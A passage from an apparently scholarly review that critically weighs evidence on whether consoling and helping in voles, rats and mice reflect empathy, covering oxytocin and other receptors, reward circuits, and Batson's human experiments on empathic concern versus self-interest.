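Observers catch their companions' distress and need the receptor to console them, but these findings do not show that the receptor is involved in catching distress. The antagonist could have stopped observers from noticing or sharing a companion's state, or it could have left the shared distress intact and removed the urge to groom. Burkett and colleagues leave this open, suggesting that blocking the receptor may disrupt "physiological, emotional, and/or behavioral responses". Measuring corticosterone in observers on the antagonist, with the barrier in place,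 would help distinguish these possibilities. If their levels still rose with their companions', the receptor would have to act at a later stage, between feeling the distress and acting on it.

### Is consoling based on empathy?

Burkett and colleagues base their case for empathy on features that researchers associate with it in people and other mammals. Besides contagion and the preference for familiar animals, they looked for a distinction between self and other. Both voles were stressed during the reunion, but only the observer increased its grooming of the other, so grooming a companion is not just a stressed vole's way of coping. The difference may still have a simple cause, because the shocked vole had been through much worse and may have been unable to groom the observer.

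In his dissertation, Burkett acknowledges that no definitive test can show that an animal's behaviour is based on empathy, largely because researchers do not agree on what empathy is. The vole evidence is quite strong if empathy means responding to another's distress through a similar feeling, but much weaker if it includes concern. Even on the first definition, the evidence does not link the feeling to the grooming.

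One of the hormone results even favours personal distress as the motive. Observers' corticosterone rose when a barrier stopped them from reaching the shocked vole, but not when they had full contact. Burkett and colleagues suggest that consoling may reduce the observer's own stress. If so, the observer has a selfish reason to groom, and it has no other way to get relief because the two voles share a cage. Emory Health Sciences' *Oxytocin receptor levels predict comforting behavior in prairie voles*, a news item about follow-up research, likewise says that some personal distress motivates comforting, while too much makes it less likely.

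The hormone result doesn't rule out concern, because a vole that felt concern might also become calmer once it could reach its companion. But the result does make relief a more plausible explanation than the word "consolation" suggests.

### Other receptors in the same region

Mandarin voles (*Microtus mandarinus*), another monogamous species, also console their partners. In *Reduced Consolation Behaviors in Physically Stressed Mandarin Voles*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2019) link a decline in consoling after chronic physical stress to the oxytocin, dopamine D2 and serotonin 1A receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex.

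Later evidence on serotonin is more direct. *Dorsal raphe nucleus to anterior cingulate cortex 5-HTergic neural circuit modulates consolation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that voles groomed distressed partners less when the neurons that supply serotonin to the cingulate were inhibited. Grooming also fell when the researchers used light to inhibit only the endings of these neurons within the cingulate. In voles whose serotonin neurons had been inhibited with a drug, activating serotonin 1A receptors in the cingulate restored the grooming.

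But inhibiting these neurons also made the voles less sociable in a test with no distressed animal, and activating the 1A receptors reversed that too. Serotonin release in the cingulate rose during sniffing, ordinary social approach and grooming. Serotonin therefore seems to support social contact in general, which consoling requires. The oxytocin antagonist was more selective. It removed the extra grooming of a shocked vole but did not change ordinary grooming.

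The inhibitory transmitter GABA also plays a part. In mandarin voles whose partners had lost a fight, an antagonist for either the oxytocin receptor or the GABA-A receptor in the cingulate blocked the extra grooming. Yet midazolam, which strengthens GABA's effects instead of blocking them, reduced helping in rats. The two results don't conflict, because the species, the behaviour and the sites of action all differ, but they show why an effect on a receptor can't simply be translated into more or less empathy.

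Calling oxytocin "the mechanism" of consolation is therefore misleading if it suggests a pathway that exists for consoling. Consoling depends on several chemical signals, and blocking any one of them can stop it. Oxytocin also has many other functions, including triggering the release of milk during nursing. It may not be necessary for every kind of caring behaviour in rodents. Hazani and colleagues conclude from their study of rats that helping does not depend on oxytocin alone.

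In mice, the hormone vasopressin seems to play a similar role. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng et al., 2026) measured how much mice groomed and licked cagemates in pain from an injection. According to *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the experiment, vasopressin promotes this grooming by acting on cells in the amygdala that connect to a reward region. Corticosterone, a stress hormone, fell in both animals. So the carer may again benefit in two ways, from less stress and from a rewarding activity, whether or not it also wants to help its cagemate.

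### The receptor and the cells that carry it

A neuron with oxytocin receptors also receives many other signals and sends output elsewhere. Blocking the receptors stops the neuron from responding to oxytocin, while silencing the neuron stops everything it does. Sarah Blumenthal, also at Emory, set out to separate these two effects.

*What Can Prairie Voles Teach Us About Empathy?* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2024) describes Blumenthal's preliminary findings, which looked simple. Voles gave a shocked partner no extra grooming if Blumenthal had deleted their oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate or inhibited cells there. Her dissertation, *Oxytocin receptor neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex regulate consoling* (Blumenthal, 2025), gives a fuller and more informative account, in which the findings are less tidy.

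She first inhibited activity in the anterior cingulate without targeting a particular type of cell, and the voles still consoled their partners. She then used genetically modified voles to inhibit only the cells that carry the oxytocin receptor. These voles consoled less and sniffed their partners more. Finally, she used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete the receptor in the cingulate. This disrupted consoling but did not change sniffing or the other behaviours she measured.

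Inhibiting cells throughout the region had less effect than inhibiting some of them, which seems odd. The cingulate may contain some cells that promote consoling and others that suppress it, so inhibiting both leaves the balance roughly the same. Or the broad method may not have inhibited enough of the relevant cells. Either way, a researcher who had run only the first experiment could easily have concluded that voles don't need the cingulate to console.

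In his dissertation, Burkett asked whether voles might groom a companion to gather information about it when it comes back smelling or acting differently. The increase in sniffing is some evidence against this, because inhibiting the cells should have reduced both grooming and sniffing if they served the same purpose. Blumenthal suggests that the cells regulate comforting and investigation in opposite directions. Part of the increase could also be a side effect of voles having more time to sniff when they groom less. But the deletion experiment reduced consoling without increasing sniffing, which suggests that spare time is not the whole explanation.

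The deletion also supports the earlier antagonist experiment. Drugs can bind to receptors other than their target, whereas CRISPR removes the receptor by altering its gene, so the two methods are unlikely to share side effects. According to *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain*, a 2025 methods paper, the usual form of CRISPR does irreparable damage to DNA. However, Blumenthal's voles otherwise behaved normally, so general harm to the cingulate is unlikely to explain their reduced consoling.

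Avoidance of others could also explain why voles without the receptor console less. *Limbic oxytocin receptor expression alters molecular signaling and social avoidance behavior* (Nerio-Morales, Boender and colleagues, 2024) links oxytocin receptor levels in several brain regions, including the anterior cingulate, to social avoidance in female prairie voles. General avoidance fits poorly with the unchanged sniffing in Blumenthal's voles and the unchanged ordinary grooming in Burkett's. But voles might avoid only distressed companions, perhaps because being near them is unpleasant. They would then console less because they responded differently to a companion's distress, even if they felt that distress just as strongly.

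Blumenthal also found that the cells with oxytocin receptors provide a substantial share of the cingulate's input to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. This connection suggests how oxytocin might turn a reaction to another's distress into an urge to approach. It doesn't show what the vole finds rewarding, which could be its partner's recovery, its own relief or the contact itself.

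### Voles born without the receptor

Experiments that deleted the receptor from the whole animal have challenged an earlier conclusion about another social behaviour, that prairie voles need oxytocin to form pair bonds. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, recounts earlier findings that infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer a particular male to a stranger, and that adding an antagonist prevented the preference.

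In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this by editing the receptor gene in single-cell embryos. They bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation, and confirmed that a chemical that normally attaches to the receptor no longer did so in their brains. They then housed each mutant with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week and let the mutant choose between this partner and a stranger.

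Mutants of both sexes, in all three lines, spent more time with their partners than with strangers. The groups ranged from 8 to 27 mutants of each sex per line. Most also attacked strangers more than partners, as bonded voles do. The mothers even nursed some of their pups, although fewer survived and the survivors weighed less.

Berendzen and colleagues tested bonding and parenting, not consolation, so their result doesn't show that voles born without the receptor would comfort a shocked companion. But it casts doubt on inferring from an antagonist's effect that a receptor is necessary, as Burkett and colleagues did.

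One explanation is that the earlier drugs had off-target effects, blocking some other receptor that voles need for bonding. This is plausible because oxytocin and vasopressin are chemically similar, and oxytocin can act on one of vasopressin's receptors, V1a. If the drugs prevented bonding this way, removing the oxytocin receptor would leave bonding intact.

Alternatively, the mutants may have compensated during development. Because they lack the receptor from conception, other signals could take over its role as they grow up, whereas an adult given an antagonist has no time to adjust. If they did compensate, the drug studies were right that normal voles use the receptor to bond, and the mutants bond in another way.

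Berendzen and colleagues looked for signs of compensation and found no increase in the production of oxytocin or vasopressin. V1a receptors appeared normal in the few mutants they checked, though they could not rule out subtler changes. Their evidence against the off-target explanation is that using viruses to alter receptor levels in particular brain regions had given much the same results as the drugs.

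Later experiments on one of the three lines make the conflict look less severe. Normal females preferred their partner after six hours together, and normal males after five days. Mutants showed no preference at those times, but females did after a day and males after a week. The receptor therefore seems to speed up bonding, though voles can bond without it given more time. This agrees with earlier evidence that blocking the receptor during a pair's first few hours together delays the bond. The mutants also had altered patterns of oxytocin and vasopressin production in the hypothalamus, so they differ from normal voles in more than the missing receptor.

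For consolation, off-target effects are the less likely explanation. Blumenthal's local deletion had the same effect as the antagonist, and in mandarin voles a V1a antagonist in the cingulate did not stop the grooming. Compensation remains possible, meaning that the receptor may be necessary for consoling only in voles that grew up with it.

The closest evidence comes from *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, in which voles that also lacked the receptor from conception were slow to learn to free a soaked cagemate. Other signals may compensate for the missing receptor in bonding, but they did not fully do so in this experiment. The eight mutants opened the door about as slowly as normal voles whose cagemate was dry, as one would expect if the mutants were indifferent to the soaked cagemate's distress.

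But the mutants also huddled less after the rescue, spent less time near the soaked vole and entered the water less often beforehand. The 14 normal voles they were compared with came from a different lineage, and the experimenters did not test the mutants with a dry cagemate. The slow learning could therefore reflect less response to the cagemate's distress, less desire for its company or a stronger dislike of water.

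## Recording and silencing brain regions while animals help

While the vole researchers started with one receptor and studied what it did, others have started with helping behaviour, looked for brain regions that are active during it, and then silenced or activated those regions.

A recording can show that activity in a brain region correlates with helping. If silencing the region stops an animal from helping, the region is necessary for helping. If activating it makes the animal help, its activity is sufficient, at least while the rest of the brain works normally. None of these findings identifies a motive by itself. Silencing the regions that control a rat's movements would stop it from opening a door, whatever its reason for opening it.

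### Trapped rats of the same strain and of another

Adult rats often free members of their own strain but seldom free rats of an unfamiliar strain. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues (2021) used this difference to separate the brain's response to a trapped rat from the activity that accompanies helping one. They placed eight male Sprague-Dawley rats with a trapped cagemate and another eight with a trapped stranger of the Long-Evans strain. Six of the rats with a cagemate came to free it regularly, while none of the rats with a stranger did.

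On the final day the experimenters latched the tubes shut, so both groups spent the session beside a rat they could not release. They counted the cells containing FOS, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in 84 areas of each brain. Both groups had more of these cells than untested rats in the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula, two regions that also respond when people see others in pain. Only the rats with a trapped cagemate also had more of them in the nucleus accumbens and several other regions involved in motivation and reward. The accumbens was the only region where activity was higher in rats that had opened the door more often.

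Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats sense and respond to the distress of strangers they do not help. If they are right, personal distress does not easily explain why rats leave strangers trapped, because a rat that has caught a stranger's distress has as much reason to end it as one that has caught a cagemate's. But activity in the cingulate or insula is not a reliable sign of distress, since both regions respond to many things that matter to an animal. In the same study, rats that had spent only three sessions with a trapped cagemate had less activity across the brain than rats that had completed the full two weeks, although their cagemates were presumably just as distressed.

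The comparison also mixes strain with familiarity, since the rat from the other strain was a stranger too. A second experiment avoided this by using strangers of the free rat's own strain, and five of eight rats became openers. An optical fibre in each free rat's accumbens recorded its activity. Activity rose when the rat approached a trapped stranger of its own strain, even before it had learned to open the door. It did not rise when the same rats approached an empty tube or a trapped rat of the other strain, though the recordings with the other strain came from only five sessions, compared with 83 with their own strain. Activity peaked when the door opened and fell when the rats ate a cranberry, which suggests that the accumbens is more involved in seeking something than in consuming it.

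The paper describes the activity specific to cagemates as a signature of "prosocial intent". This claims too much, because a rat that merely wanted to join another of its own strain would probably show the same pattern. The researchers accept that their data cannot rule this out. They also point out that rats used to opening the door may have been frustrated to find it latched. A comparison with an ordinary reward would have helped, but only two of eight rats learned to open the tube for chocolate. The evidence is correlational and fits an interest in company at least as well as concern for the other rat.

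The researchers also used a dye that travels backwards along nerve fibres to find the cingulate cells that send signals to the accumbens. In 13 rats, the share of these cells that had been active accounted for about a third of the variation in how often the rats opened the door (r² = 0.37). Activity in the cingulate as a whole was unrelated to door-opening. Blumenthal's vole experiments point to the same connection, which makes the finding more interesting. However, the researchers examined several inputs to the accumbens and found a relationship for only this one (p = 0.03), so it could be a chance result.

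Rats do not show the bias against other strains at every age. In *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) found that adolescents freed rats of both strains.

### Rats that never open the door

Even when a cagemate is trapped, about 30% of rats typically don't become regular openers. Hazani and colleagues suggest that these rats may be less sociable or less empathic, may be too distressed to act, or may never learn how the door works. In their largest experiment, the trapped rat in 12 of the 32 pairs opened the door from the inside before the experimenters fitted a blocker. This suggests another explanation, since a free rat that has watched its cagemate get out unaided has less reason to help, whatever its motive.

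FOS was measured only in males. Openers had more activity than non-openers in the accumbens, and also in the insula and cingulate. So activity in the regions associated with empathy differed between helpers and non-helpers within one strain, although in 2021 these regions had responded to trapped rats of both strains. This finding is less independent than it seems, because 13 of the 21 rats in this part of the study came from the 2021 experiments and the other eight were controls.

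Hazani and colleagues also measured the RNA from which cells make the oxytocin receptor, comparing ten openers with ten non-openers. The openers had more of it in the accumbens but not in the anterior insula. If more receptors in the accumbens make company more rewarding, this finding supports the wish for company as the motive. The openers and their cagemates had also been more sociable before the test, which strengthens that interpretation. But the researchers collected the brains three days after testing ended. Twelve days of releasing a cagemate and then spending time with it could have raised the openers' receptor levels, so the difference may be a result of helping rather than a cause.

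### Neurons that respond to the rat's own pain and another's

FOS builds up over an hour or so and cannot show what a neuron was responding to. *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports direct recordings from cingulate neurons. Some responded both when a laser caused the rat pain and when the rat watched another rat receive foot shocks. Most of these did not respond to a sound the rat had learned to fear, so they were not simply responding to danger.

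The researchers then trained a decoder, a statistical rule for reading information from neural activity, on recordings made while the rat watched another rat receive shocks. The decoder could estimate how strong the other rat's shocks were and also how intense the rat's own pain was. This suggests that the cingulate represents a rat's own pain and another rat's pain in a partly shared way.

Rats normally freeze when they see another rat shocked. When Carrillo and colleagues deactivated the cingulate, rats froze less at the other's shocks but as much as before at a sound they feared. The sound is a good specificity control because it shows that the rats could still feel fear and freeze. The cingulate is therefore necessary for a normal response to another's pain. The freezing does not seem to be imitation. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* points out that rats freeze more when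 their companion freezes more, but not at the same moments, and that they do not copy the jumps of a shocked rat.

This is strong evidence for emotional contagion, but the watching rat had no way to help. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues let rats press either of two levers for food. Once a rat had come to prefer one lever, the experimenters made that lever also shock a rat next door. On average, rats then used it less, and those that had been shocked themselves reduced their use of it more. The rats still avoided the harmful lever when it gave twice as much food as the other, but not when it gave three times as much.

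Deactivating the cingulate reduced this avoidance. The rats could still change their choices in general, so the drug had not simply made them keep pressing a preferred lever. Rats therefore need cingulate activity to avoid harming others as much as they normally do. This extends the evidence from freezing to choices that affect another animal.

The experiment rules out a wish for company fairly well, since neither lever brought the rats together, but it does not distinguish concern from personal distress. A negative reinforcer is something an animal acts to stop or avoid, and a rat that finds its neighbour's squeals unpleasant has a selfish reason to choose the other lever. As with midazolam, a treatment that dulls the rat's response to its neighbour's distress could weaken either motive. The limit on what rats will give up does not show which motive they have either, because people who care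 about others also have limits.

### Mice that rouse unconscious companions

In 2025 several groups described behaviour in mice that resembles first aid. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports how mice responded to an anaesthetised companion. They sniffed and groomed it, then turned to its mouth. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they pulled its tongue in more than half of cases, and when the researchers had put an object in its mouth, the pulling removed the object 80% of the time.

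The bystander's actions do help the anaesthetised mouse. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found that ten anaesthetised mice with a bystander could turn themselves upright again sooner than nine without one. Pinching an anaesthetised mouse's tongue also shortened its recovery, while pinching its paw or back did not. This explains why tongue-pulling works, but the mice had no obvious way of knowing that it would.

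The groups located several circuits that control the bystander's behaviour. Cao and colleagues studied cells in the thalamus that project to the accumbens. Tongue-pulling increased when they activated this pathway and decreased when they inhibited it. Sun, Wu and Hong (2025), in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, found that neurons in the medial amygdala responded differently to awake and sedated companions. Mice groomed the sedated animal's head less when the researchers used light to silence inhibitory neurons there, and more when they activated those neurons. These circuits are therefore necessary for the full response, and activating them is enough to increase it.

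*Mice Exhibit Altruistic Rescue Behavior Driven by Oxytocin* (Hu, 2025) summarises a fourth group's finding that mice do this without training or external reward. The group traced the behaviour to two oxytocin pathways, one for its emotional part and one for its movements. Neuroscience News reports that helping also reduced the bystander's own stress, so relief is a possible motive here too.

*Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* (Arakawa, 2025) offers a much simpler explanation of the findings by Sun, Zhang and colleagues. The unconscious mice in their study lay on their backs, an unusual position for a mouse, and so did the dead mice, which the bystanders treated the same way. The "sleeping" mice lay on their bellies, and the bystanders mostly left them alone. Perhaps an upturned face and an open mouth are enough to prompt a mouse to groom and clear away debris.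 Arakawa also thinks oxytocin might only make the mouse approach, and the open mouth would then prompt the grooming and clearing.

This is a serious objection, and a simple experiment could test it by placing sleeping and anaesthetised mice in both positions. Cao and colleagues' mice did not pull the tongues of dead companions, so an open mouth alone may not be enough to prompt tongue-pulling, although a corpse also differs from a living mouse in warmth and smell. Burkett, who led the vole study, argues in OPB's *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (2025) that the mice cannot be responding by reflex, because they did more for familiar companions than for strangers. But an automatic response can also depend on familiarity, and the male mice in Cao's study treated strangers and cagemates alike.

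Concern, personal distress and an interest in company could all motivate the helping here. An unconscious mouse does not squeal or writhe, so emotional contagion is a weaker explanation than it was for trapped rats and shocked voles. However, a motionless companion might itself be alarming. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, mention the suggestion that rodents that seem to help are really avoiding alarm or preparing for a threat. A bystander might also wake an unconscious mouse to regain a companion.

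### Was reward what the animal wanted?

Reward regions appear in many of these experiments, and the latest work gives them a larger role. *Shared neural substrates of prosocial and parenting behaviors* (2026), from Hong's group, reports that mice that showed more parental care also groomed stressed adults more. According to its abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, the medial preoptic area, a region involved in parenting, can increase or decrease this grooming. A talk summary from Peking University adds that parenting and grooming both require dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The shared circuitry supports the idea that comforting evolved from parental care, but that origin would not reveal an animal's motive for comforting another.

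*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, the study of mice whose cagemates were in pain, provides more direct evidence that caregiving and reward are linked. The amygdala cells that vasopressin acts on project to the ventral tegmental area, a source of the brain's dopamine. Silencing this projection reduced caregiving, and activating it increased caregiving. Mice also came to prefer a chamber where the researchers activated the projection, so they evidently found the activation rewarding.

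Activity in an animal's reward circuits when it helps does not show that it helps for its own pleasure. A man who finds his lost dog is delighted because he wanted the dog back safe. If he had wanted only pleasure, a drug that made him feel just as good would have served equally well. The philosopher Joseph Butler argued similarly in 1726 that people get pleasure from achieving many of their aims only because they already wanted something other than pleasure.

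The argument does not establish concern either. Someone might search for lost dogs because he enjoys the reunion, and then the dog's safety would be only a means to his pleasure. Reward regions would presumably be active, during the search and at its end, both in him and in a man who searches for the dog's sake. Similarly, a rat that opens a door gets what it wanted whether it acted for company, for relief or for its cagemate's sake, so recording reward activity cannot distinguish these motives. An experimenter has to separate the reward from the other animal's welfare and see which one the helper pursues.

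Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, did this for one reward, the company of the freed rat. They put a clear, perforated divider across the arena, so that when the free rat opened the door, the trapped rat came out on the far side. Five of eight rats became openers with a trapped cagemate, and four of eight did with a trapped stranger of another strain. None of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a second group of 56 rats, male and female, 31 became openers.

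These rats had never had a reunion in the test, so the habit that critics suspected in 2011 cannot explain their behaviour. Opening the door left the two rats farther apart, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for company. However, Silberberg's group and Han and colleagues found that rats without contact slowed down or stopped. Ruzal and colleagues also used a fairly lenient criterion, at one point counting a rat as an opener if it opened the door in a third of sessions. In their first group, rats with a trapped stranger did not open the door significantly faster or more often over the days, although in the second group such rats' opening times did change significantly.

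The rats' help for strangers is surprising because adult rats rarely free them in the ordinary test. Perhaps the divider removes the threat of meeting an unfamiliar rat. Ruzal and colleagues also suggest that releasing the stranger may reduce the free rat's distress by putting more distance between them. In that case the motive would be personal distress rather than concern. So the experiment weakens the case for company as the motive, but not the case for personal distress or concern.

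With the divider in place, FOS levels in the accumbens were no higher than in untested rats. The researchers then silenced the accumbens in rats taking the test without the divider. They used a virus to give its neurons an artificial receptor that let an injected drug quieten them. Seven trained rats kept opening the door under the drug. Another eight rats received the drug on the first, third and fifth days, and five of them still became openers. Although the accumbens had been the region most closely associated with helping in 2021, helping apparently did not depend on it.

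This is evidence against the idea that rats open the door for a reward that the accumbens provides. The evidence would be stronger if the rats had received the drug on every day of learning. They could have learned on the days between injections, and the trained rats may have been opening the door from habit. Because the groups were small, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

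Ruzal and colleagues also conclude that the accumbens supports social contact but not helping. The evidence that it supports social contact is weak. Rats in the learning group spent less time sniffing and following their companion on the third day, when they were injected with the drug, than on the second day, when they had no injection. The stress of the injection or the passing of a day could explain the drop. Contact did not change significantly in the trained rats, which also had sessions with a saline injection.

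If silencing the accumbens had stopped the rats from helping, the result would have been harder to interpret, because reward circuits help animals pursue many kinds of goals. Even a rat that wanted its cagemate's welfare as an end in itself might need those circuits to act.

Activating such a circuit is no easier to interpret. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating* reports that when the amygdala cells were switched on, mice groomed their cagemates whether or not the cagemates were in pain, and mice that were alone made licking movements. The activity is therefore sufficient to produce the actions of caregiving, even with no animal to care for. However, during activation, mice licked the site of a cagemate's injury only when the cagemate was in pain.

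The same study could be adapted to test whether mice help in order to relieve their own stress. Mice kept behind a divider from a cagemate in pain had raised stress hormone levels, and when the divider was removed they groomed the cagemate about as much as mice that had been with it from the start. Using light to activate the projection to the ventral tegmental area kept those levels near normal while the divider was still in place. The researchers could calm a mouse this way, switch off the light and then remove the divider. If the mouse still groomed its cagemate as much as usual, relief from its own stress would be a poor explanation. If it groomed less, the result would be as ambiguous as the one with midazolam.

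## Human experiments that separate concern from self-interest

People act for the results they expect, so an experimenter can test their motives by changing what they expect. This is much easier with people than with rats. An experimenter can show two volunteers the same suffering stranger, tell them different things about what will happen next, and see whether they act differently. To change what a free rat expects, an experimenter has to change what it sees, hears or smells, and the rat may respond to the new sight, sound or smell instead.

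People can describe their feelings, and they can choose to give up money or accept pain for someone else while in a brain scanner. Their reports are not enough on their own, since people often misjudge their motives or prefer a flattering account of them. But researchers can check the reports against the choices, and both against the brain measurements, which makes people the reference case for claims about motive.

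Many psychologists used to accept psychological egoism, the view that a person's ultimate goal is always some benefit to themselves. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson quotes the French moralist La Rochefoucauld, who called even the most disinterested love "but a kind of bargain". Batson defends a rival view, the empathy-altruism hypothesis. It holds that empathic concern, the sympathy or compassion people feel for someone in need, gives them the ultimate goal of improving that person's welfare.

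Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argue only that some helping has another person's welfare as its ultimate goal. They accept that people may also help for selfish reasons. A nephew who visits his aunt to secure an inheritance does want her to enjoy the visit, but only as a means to the inheritance, so her enjoyment is not his ultimate goal.

### Helping when leaving is easy

In 1981, Batson, Duncan and colleagues asked 44 women to watch a student called Elaine receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape, but the women believed they were watching her live. She reacted badly, and after two rounds the experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place.

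To vary how much empathy a volunteer felt, the experimenters told her that Elaine's values and interests were either similar to her own or quite different. They also told her either that she needed to watch only the first two rounds, so she could now leave, or that she had to watch all ten.

As with the rats, a volunteer who wants only her own relief should leave if she easily can, so easy escape should reduce helping however much empathy volunteers feel. If empathy produces concern for Elaine, leaving won't satisfy a volunteer who feels it, because Elaine will still get the shocks. Easy escape should then reduce helping among volunteers with little empathy but not among those with a lot.

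The table gives the percentage of volunteers who offered to take Elaine's place, with 11 in each group.

| | Escape easy | Escape hard |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

An easy exit cut helping by 46 percentage points among the low-empathy volunteers. Among the high-empathy volunteers, helping rose by 9 points, which is a difference of one person. The evidence for concern is the difference between these two changes:

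(64 − 18) − (82 − 91) = 55 percentage points

This argument depends on the low-empathy volunteers. If they had also stayed to help, the most likely explanation would have been that the exit wasn't tempting enough, or that refusing felt too embarrassing. The rat experiment with a dark compartment also offered an exit, but it did not compare rats that cared more about their cagemates with rats that cared less.

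Groups of 11 are small, but In-Mind's *Altruism*, a magazine article on the research, reports more than half a dozen experiments that used the same reasoning. When empathic concern was low, people consistently helped less if escape was easy.

In a 1983 experiment, Batson's group compared volunteers who felt mainly distress with volunteers who felt mainly empathy. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the distressed volunteers were more likely to help when they had to keep watching. Personal distress can evidently be a powerful reason to help when helping is the only way to end it. How much someone helps is therefore a poor guide to whether they are motivated by concern.

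### Pills that did nothing

Psychologists also tested motives with pills, though these pills contained no active drug. They worked by changing what volunteers believed about their own feelings.

Coke, Batson and McDavis (1978) tested whether people must feel something before they help. They played volunteers a recorded appeal about a student who was struggling to support her younger siblings after their parents had died. They asked some volunteers to imagine how the student felt and others to attend to the broadcasting technique. They had given every volunteer a placebo, described as either relaxing or arousing.

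A volunteer who felt stirred up by the appeal could attribute the feeling to the pill if she believed it was arousing. If she believed it was relaxing, she was more likely to conclude that the student's troubles had moved her. Volunteers offered the most help when they had imagined the student's feelings and believed the pill was relaxing.

Coke and colleagues explained this with a two-stage model, in which taking another person's perspective produces empathic emotion, which then increases the wish to see that person's need reduced. In *The Role of Dispositional Empathy*, Archer and Gollwitzer (1981) accept that both stages matter but argue that the model leaves out other influences, including people's expectation of being judged.

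Even without that complication, the pill experiment has the same limitation as the midazolam experiment in rats. A volunteer who thinks a pill caused her feelings may no longer think that the student needs her, or may no longer expect helping to make her feel better. The concern and relief explanations therefore both predict that she will help less.

The second experiment in the 1981 paper was more informative because it combined a pill with the escape design. Watching Elaine tends to make people feel both uneasy and sympathetic. Batson and colleagues told some volunteers that their pill would cause uneasiness, so these volunteers attributed only their sympathy to Elaine's plight. They told others that it would cause warmth and sensitivity, so these volunteers attributed only their uneasiness to her plight.

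When escape was easy, 83% of the volunteers who thought their response to Elaine was mainly sympathy offered to take her place, compared with 33% of those who thought it was mainly uneasiness. When escape was hard, the figures were 58% and 75%. The pills were inert and Elaine's behaviour was the same throughout, so neither a drug's side effects nor a difference in her suffering can explain the result. Similarity to Elaine can't explain it either, since the experimenters no longer used it to vary empathy.

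Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested a different selfish motive. Empathy for a suffering person also makes people sad, and most people have learned that doing a good deed lifts their mood. Leaving would spare a volunteer the sight of Elaine suffering but wouldn't end the sadness, so a sad volunteer would have a selfish reason to help even when leaving was easy.

In 1987 Cialdini and his colleagues tested whether people help in order to improve their own mood. They gave some volunteers a "mood-fixing" placebo, a pill that would supposedly keep their mood the same for about half an hour, whatever they did. Believing this should remove the reason to help for people who help to cheer themselves up, but not for those who help out of concern. Volunteers encouraged to feel empathy helped less when they believed their mood was fixed, as Cialdini's account predicts.

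The experiment was ingenious because it removed the expected benefit of helping without changing the sadness. However, hearing about a pill that freezes emotions might also have distracted volunteers from the person in need. If they then felt less empathy, the empathy-altruism hypothesis would also predict less helping.

Batson and colleagues replied in 1989 with experiments that did not need a mood-fixing pill. They led some volunteers to expect that their mood would soon improve whether or not they helped. High-empathy volunteers who expected this improvement helped as much as those who expected none, and more than low-empathy volunteers. This is hard to explain if people help to repair their mood, since these volunteers could have waited to feel better. The design also at least partly avoids the problem of distraction, because the improvement in mood had not happened yet.

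Batson's group also tested whether empathic people help for the pleasure of seeing someone recover. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments. In one, only some of the volunteers expected to hear whether the woman they could help had improved. If people helped for the joy of good news, those who expected no news should have helped less. In the other two, volunteers learned that a needy person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, then chose whether to get an update on the person's condition. Someone seeking joy should want the update more when good news is likely. None of the three experiments matched the joy explanation's predictions.

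Cialdini and colleagues raised a subtler objection in *Reinterpreting the empathy altruism relationship* (1997). They granted that Batson seemed to have prevailed in important respects, though perhaps not on every point. But they argued that the conditions that make people feel empathy, such as similarity or closeness, may also make them see the other person as partly themselves. In three studies, a measure of this "oneness" accounted for the link between empathic concern and willingness to help.

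If that is right, helping another person would be an indirect way of helping oneself. Batson accepts that his hypothesis needs a clear distinction between self and other. But a volunteer who takes Elaine's place presumably knows that she will feel the shocks and Elaine won't. A feeling of oneness may well explain why people come to care about someone, but that doesn't mean the welfare they care about is their own.

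### Painkillers that were placebos

Believing that one has taken a painkiller can also reduce pain, and this effect depends partly on the body's own opioids. In 2015, Rütgen and colleagues at the University of Vienna used this effect to test whether people who feel less pain themselves also respond less to pain in others. They gave volunteers an inert pill described as a strong painkiller. The volunteers rated electric shocks as less painful, both when they received them and when they believed another person was receiving them. They also found watching the other person less unpleasant.

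Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, largely removed these effects. This suggests that the opioid system regulates both a person's own pain and the response to another's. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) note in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* that these placebo studies all came from their own laboratory and have not been independently replicated. They add that volunteers may have guessed what the experimenters expected.

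The Vienna laboratory then studied helping in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), which compared 45 people who took the fake painkiller with 45 who took no pill. On each of 75 trials, a stranger would supposedly get six very painful shocks if the volunteer rested. The volunteer could spare the stranger between one and five of them by squeezing a handgrip at 30% to 70% of full strength.

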